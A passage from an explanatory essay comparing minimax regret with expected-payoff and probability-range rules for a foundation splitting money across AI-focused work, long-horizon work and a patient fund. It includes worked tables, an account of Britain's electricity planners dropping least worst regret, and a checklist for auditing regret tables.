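That result doesn't apply when all the money goes to one option. If the patient fund is added as an option, with payoffs of 20 units for 2030 and 110 for 2070, the minimax regret choice changes to long-horizon work. Long-horizon work has a higher expected payoff than AI-focused work only if p, the chance that transformative AI arrives around 2030, is below 36 per cent. It has a higher expected payoff than the fund only if 10p is more than 50(1 − p), which requires p to be above 83 per cent. No value of p meets both conditions, so long-horizon work never has the highest expected payoff.

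| Chance of the 2030 scenario | AI-focused work | Long-horizon work | Patient fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 54 | 92 |
| 50% | 65 | 45 | 65 |
| 80% | 98 | 36 | 38 |
| 90% | 109 | 33 | 29 |

A board that chooses long-horizon work gives up at least 20 expected units compared with the best option, whatever the true probability is. The loss is smallest at even odds. No trustee could therefore use their own forecast to defend the choice.

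Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three scenarios. Their figures are costs, and the lowest cost in each scenario is zero, so the costs are also the regrets.

| Cost | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Option y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Option z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The minimax regret choice is x. But x has a lower expected cost than z only if scenario A's probability is above 75 per cent, and a lower expected cost than y only if it is below a third. Both conditions can't hold, so x never has the lowest expected cost. With equal probabilities it has the highest, at 3.3 against 2.3 for y and 1.7 for z. Minimax regret is therefore not roughly equivalent to giving all scenarios equal weight, as is commonly believed because it treats them alike.

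Their simulation, described earlier, suggests that such failures do little harm on average. Minimax regret had an average cost of 0.3286, against 0.3429 for choosing by worst cost. A planner who knew that the odds were even and minimised expected cost would average 0.325. Minimax regret is only about 1 per cent worse than this best possible rule on these problems, while the worst-cost rule is more than 5 per cent worse. But the test favours minimax regret, because the scenarios are equally likely. In the original worked table, a funder with good evidence that the 2030 scenario has a 10 per cent chance would expect 57 units from long-horizon work and only 21 from the minimax regret choice.

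Splitting the money solves the problem with the patient fund. Minimax regret then recommends giving half to AI-focused work and half to the fund, which yields 65 expected units at even odds, the most any option can yield at those odds. The risk of choosing an option that isn't best at any probability falls mainly on boards that put all their money in one place or choose among large indivisible grants.

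### What a funder gains by leaving probabilities out

Minimax regret is most useful when trustees disagree about dates and their disagreement affects the choice. Suppose one trustee gives the 2030 scenario a 20 per cent chance and another gives it 60 per cent. Their average, 40 per cent, would put the whole budget into AI-focused work, which the first trustee expects to lose 22 units compared with long-horizon work. Under the 64 per cent split, the first trustee expects to lose 14 units and the second 12, which both may find easier to accept. If their figures were 40 and 95 per cent, both would choose AI-focused work, so the disagreement would not affect the choice.

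A weaker argument for minimax regret is that a rule without probabilities looks easier to defend in public, since nobody can accuse the board of choosing a convenient forecast. The board still chooses the options, the dates and the unit, though, and an outsider can spot and criticise a stated probability of 60 per cent more easily than a column missing from the table.

The rule also limits the loss when a forecast is badly wrong. A funder who is 80 per cent sure of 2030 and gives everything to AI-focused work will lose 50 of a possible 60 units if AI arrives in 2070. The 64 per cent split would reduce that loss to 32. If the forecast is sound, a funder who chooses the split gives up 22 expected units, getting 76 instead of 98. A funder who puts the chance of 2030 at 40 per cent gives up only 2.

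Even this protection is limited, because minimax regret guards against falling far short of the best result, not necessarily against a bad result. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives an example in which a planner uses a forecast of where customers will be to place a service hub, aiming for a small average squared distance to them. However wrong the forecast might be, the hub that minimises the largest regret has a larger worst-case average squared distance than the hub placed by trusting the forecast. It also does worse if the forecast is exactly right. This happens because regret counts a missed gain in a favourable scenario as heavily as an equal loss in a bad one.

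The worked table has the same feature. A funder who trusts a forecast that gives transformative AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving around 2030 chooses long-horizon work, which has an expected payoff of 51 units and yields at least 30. A funder who uses minimax regret chooses AI-focused work, which has an expected payoff of 43 under the same forecast and could yield only 10.

Kurtz and van Parys propose a different target for people whose forecasts lack reliable error margins. For each possible size of forecast error, they compare a plan's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost that someone who knew the size of the error could have achieved, and they keep the largest gap small. With a forecast of 30 per cent, the simplest version gives about 20 per cent of a split budget to AI-focused work. But because the method compares worst results, it has the same weakness that led Savage to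 replace Wald's rule. If an early arrival makes the world 100 units worse off whatever the funder does, the AI share rises to about 85 per cent.

### Ignoring evidence about likelihood

The main objection to minimax regret is that it gives the same answer whether the 2030 scenario has a 1 per cent chance or a 99 per cent chance. A funder who follows it may give up a large expected gain, or neglect a likely harm, to guard against something unlikely. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but people have evidence about it, and using a rule that ignores all of that evidence seems to assume they know less than they do.

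Critics often call minimax regret extremely *ambiguity-averse*, meaning that it favors options with known odds over options with unknown odds. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) describes the standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the color of a randomly drawn ball wins $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of drawing black fits both preferences, because the first implies that it is below one in three and the second implies that it is above.

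The label fits maximin better than minimax regret. Maximin picks the red bet because its expected value is $33 whatever the urn contains, while the black bet could be worth nothing. Minimax regret is indifferent between them, because the red bet is worth $33 less than the black bet if all 60 unknown balls are black and $33 more if none are. With two options, minimax regret gives the same result as assuming odds in the middle of the range, and it starts to favour hedges only when the options include a compromise or a split. The complaint about discarded evidence still applies, since the middle of the range may be far from what the evidence supports.

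One remedy is to leave out scenarios that are too unlikely to matter, but the board then has to use probabilities crudely to decide which ones those are. Suppose it drops any scenario with less than a 10 per cent chance. If its forecast for "no transformative AI by 2100" is 11 per cent, that column stays in the table and AI-focused work gets 45 per cent of the money. If the forecast falls to 9 per cent, the column goes and the share rises to 64 per cent, so a change of two percentage points moves about $19 million to AI-focused work.

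Climate planners handle a similar difficulty by having experts agree on a small set of socioeconomic scenarios, then looking for policies that do well enough in the harsher ones. A foundation could also let the people affected by its grants help choose the scenarios. Both practices make the choice of scenarios more legitimate, but somebody still has to judge which futures are plausible.

### Using a range of probabilities

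A funder who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range, such as 20 to 50 per cent for the 2030 scenario. Mogensen discusses a permissive rule for this situation called *maximality*, under which an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range. The two original causes are both acceptable for this range, because the break-even probability of 36 per cent lies inside it. The board doesn't have to invent a preference between them, but it still has no decision.

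Maximality can also accept an option that isn't best at any probability. If the range is 20 to 90 per cent and the patient fund is on the list, long-horizon work is acceptable because it beats AI-focused work at 20 per cent and the fund at 90 per cent. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the *liberal rule*, accepts only options that are best at some probability in the range, so it excludes long-horizon work. Mogensen hesitates over this rule partly because it would also forbid the common preferences about Ellsberg's urn. The funder can avoid this dispute by adding splits to the list. An equal split between AI-focused work and the fund beats long-horizon work at every probability above zero, so both rules then exclude long-horizon work.

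The compromise that Anderson and Zachary suggest for core scenarios also works with a range of probabilities. The funder calculates each option's expected regret at every probability in the range and picks the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. The table shows the largest expected regret for each of the three undivided options.

| Range for the chance of 2030 | AI-focused work | Long-horizon work | Patient fund | Choice |
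|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 100 | 90 | 100 | Long-horizon work |
| 10 to 90% | 90 | 86 | 90 | Long-horizon work |
| 20 to 50% | 80 | 70 | 50 | Patient fund |
| 50 to 80% | 50 | 82 | 80 | AI-focused work |

The first row is ordinary minimax regret. Long-horizon work can be chosen only if the range extends above 83 per cent, so even modest evidence is enough to rule out the choice that no probability supports.

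For a budget split between the two original causes, the probability range matters only if it excludes the break-even of 36 per cent. The 64 per cent split has an expected regret of about 32 units at every probability, and it is the best split for any range that includes the break-even. All the money should go to AI-focused work if the whole range is above 36 per cent, and to long-horizon work if the whole range is below it. The board can stop refining its forecast once it knows which of these three cases applies.

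### Uncertainty about the rule itself

The choice between these rules can matter as much as the forecast. *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) shows this for donors who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Davis kept the moral and factual assumptions fixed and changed only the method of combining them. Depending on the method, at least 75 per cent of the money could go to global health, to animal welfare or to reducing catastrophic risks. In another test, adding a pest management project to a list of nine projects changed the allocation substantially under one voting method and slightly under others.

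Davis leans towards diversifying and argues that the evidence for any one of these methods is weak, since it consists mostly of thought experiments in which every theory has some unwelcome implication. The same caution applies to arrival dates, but some rules are still better than others for some decisions. A rule has failed on that table if it recommends an undivided option whose expected value is at least 20 units below the best option's, whatever the odds, even if the rule does well on other tables.

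Running both rules shows how much money depends on the choice between them. If the board puts the chance that transformative AI arrives around 2030 above 36 per cent, maximising expected payoff sends all $100 million to AI-focused work and minimax regret sends $64 million, so the rules disagree about only $36 million. Below 36 per cent, maximising expected payoff sends everything to long-horizon work, while minimax regret still sends it $36 million, so they disagree about $64 million.

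### How Britain's electricity planners moved away from regret

For years the operator of Britain's electricity system used "least worst regret" to choose which parts of the transmission network to reinforce, comparing costs across several energy scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The operator, now called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), is preparing a long-term Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP). NESO's *CSNP Decision Making Tool*, the page for a £90,000 project that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, gives two reasons for reviewing the method. NESO was about to replace its nearer-term scenarios with a single pathway, and it needed to build ahead of demand, for which a risk-averse rule seemed unsuitable.

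Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, carried out the review for NESO and found that the results of least worst regret often depended in unintuitive ways on exactly which scenarios the planners used. They recommended *robust Bayesian analysis* instead. The planner calculates the expected cost of every plan under many combinations of scenario probabilities, then looks for a plan that is cheapest, or nearly so, under every plausible combination. Least worst regret came second of the four shortlisted methods. Stan Zachary was one of the reviewers, so the review is not independent of the criticisms in his paper with Anderson.

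The reviewers tried both methods on data from an earlier planning round, with five possible reinforcements (A to E) and four scenarios. The least worst regret choice was to build all five, which also had the lowest expected cost in 99.4 per cent of the combinations of scenario probabilities. The reviewers then added £10 million to the cost of that plan in one scenario, an increase of 0.04 per cent. This changed the least worst regret choice to a plan without D, which was now cheapest in 57 per cent of the combinations. Building all five was cheapest in nearly all the rest.

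The answer changed under both methods, so the example doesn't show that robust Bayesian analysis is more stable. Its advantage was revealing a near tie, though a planner using least worst regret could have seen one by comparing the largest regrets of the top two plans. Palmer and colleagues also point out that robust Bayesian analysis shows which scenario probabilities would make another plan better. In the first test, the plan with all five reinforcements was worse than another only when one particular scenario had a probability below about 10 per cent.

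Palmer and colleagues call these percentages "confidence", but a plan that is cheapest in 57 per cent of the combinations doesn't have a 57 per cent chance of being right, because the calculation treats every combination as equally plausible. In the worked table, AI-focused work is best for every probability of 2030 between 36 and 100 per cent, which is 64 per cent of the range. A funder who thinks 2030 has a 20 per cent chance should still choose long-horizon work. The sweep is more useful for finding options that are never best. If the patient fund is included, AI-focused work and the fund are each best in half the range, and long-horizon work is best in none of it.

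At the time, NESO was also considering a weighted version of least worst regret, in which planners multiply each regret by the importance of its scenario. With two options and two dates, this gives the same choice as maximising expected payoff if the weights are the probabilities. But it doesn't solve the problem with the patient fund. If the weight on 2030 is between 33 and 53 per cent, the weighted rule still picks long-horizon work.

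NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026), published in April, takes a different approach from the review. According to NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP) Methodology appendices* (2026), NESO will design the electricity network for one pathway, which the UK energy secretary will select. It will filter designs by net present value (discounted benefits minus discounted costs), then rank the rest by their effects on the environment and communities and by how easy they are to build and operate. The final design will depend on a cost-benefit analysis of the shortlist and on effects that NESO can't express in money. None of the steps NESO lists for choosing a design involves calculating regret or trying a range of probabilities. NESO may test designs against other pathways, or against different costs and delivery dates, if the plan's governing bodies think it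 appropriate.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, wanted a firmer commitment to sensitivity testing. Its *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) approved the method on condition that NESO submit a framework for this testing by 31 December 2027. Ofgem called this critical to ensuring that decisions hold up if costs, delivery dates or market conditions change.

The funder can borrow the sensitivity tests but not the single pathway. A government can use subsidies, planning rules and contracts to help bring about the energy pathway it chooses. A foundation has no comparable power over when transformative AI arrives, so adopting 2030 as the official date would ignore the uncertainty it needs to plan for.

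### How to audit someone else's regret table

These checks need only the payoff table and a spreadsheet, apart from the few that require questions to its author.

1. Recalculate every regret down its column. The formula in the review by Palmer and colleagues does this correctly, but the description beside it subtracts the lowest cost along the row. Making the same mistake in the worked table gives AI-focused work a regret of 110 and long-horizon work 30, which reverses the recommendation.

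2. Check that each row describes the same grants at every date, and that all the dates refer to the same event.

3. Ask which feasible options are missing, especially splits and anything that would be best at some date. Then remove each listed option in turn and see whether the recommendation changes.

4. Find the dates that determine the result by deleting one column at a time. Ask the author why those dates belong in the table and whether a more extreme date nearby would replace them.

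5. Repeat the calculation with regret measured as wasted money. If the recommendation changes, as it does for the undivided choice in the worked table, the author should explain why the chosen unit suits this funder.

6. Work out the break-even probability for the recommended option against each rival. If no probability satisfies all the conditions at once, reject the recommendation or look for a split that does better.

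7. Compare the break-even with the author's own forecast, if there is one. When they point to different options, ask how many expected units the recommendation gives up and what the funder gets in return.

8. Find the smallest change in each payoff that would reverse the choice. Then check how much the top two options differ, because a reversal between two nearly equal plans costs little.

9. Ask for dated records of when the author settled the options, dates and unit. If the author settled any of them after seeing the payoffs, test the alternatives that the author rejected.
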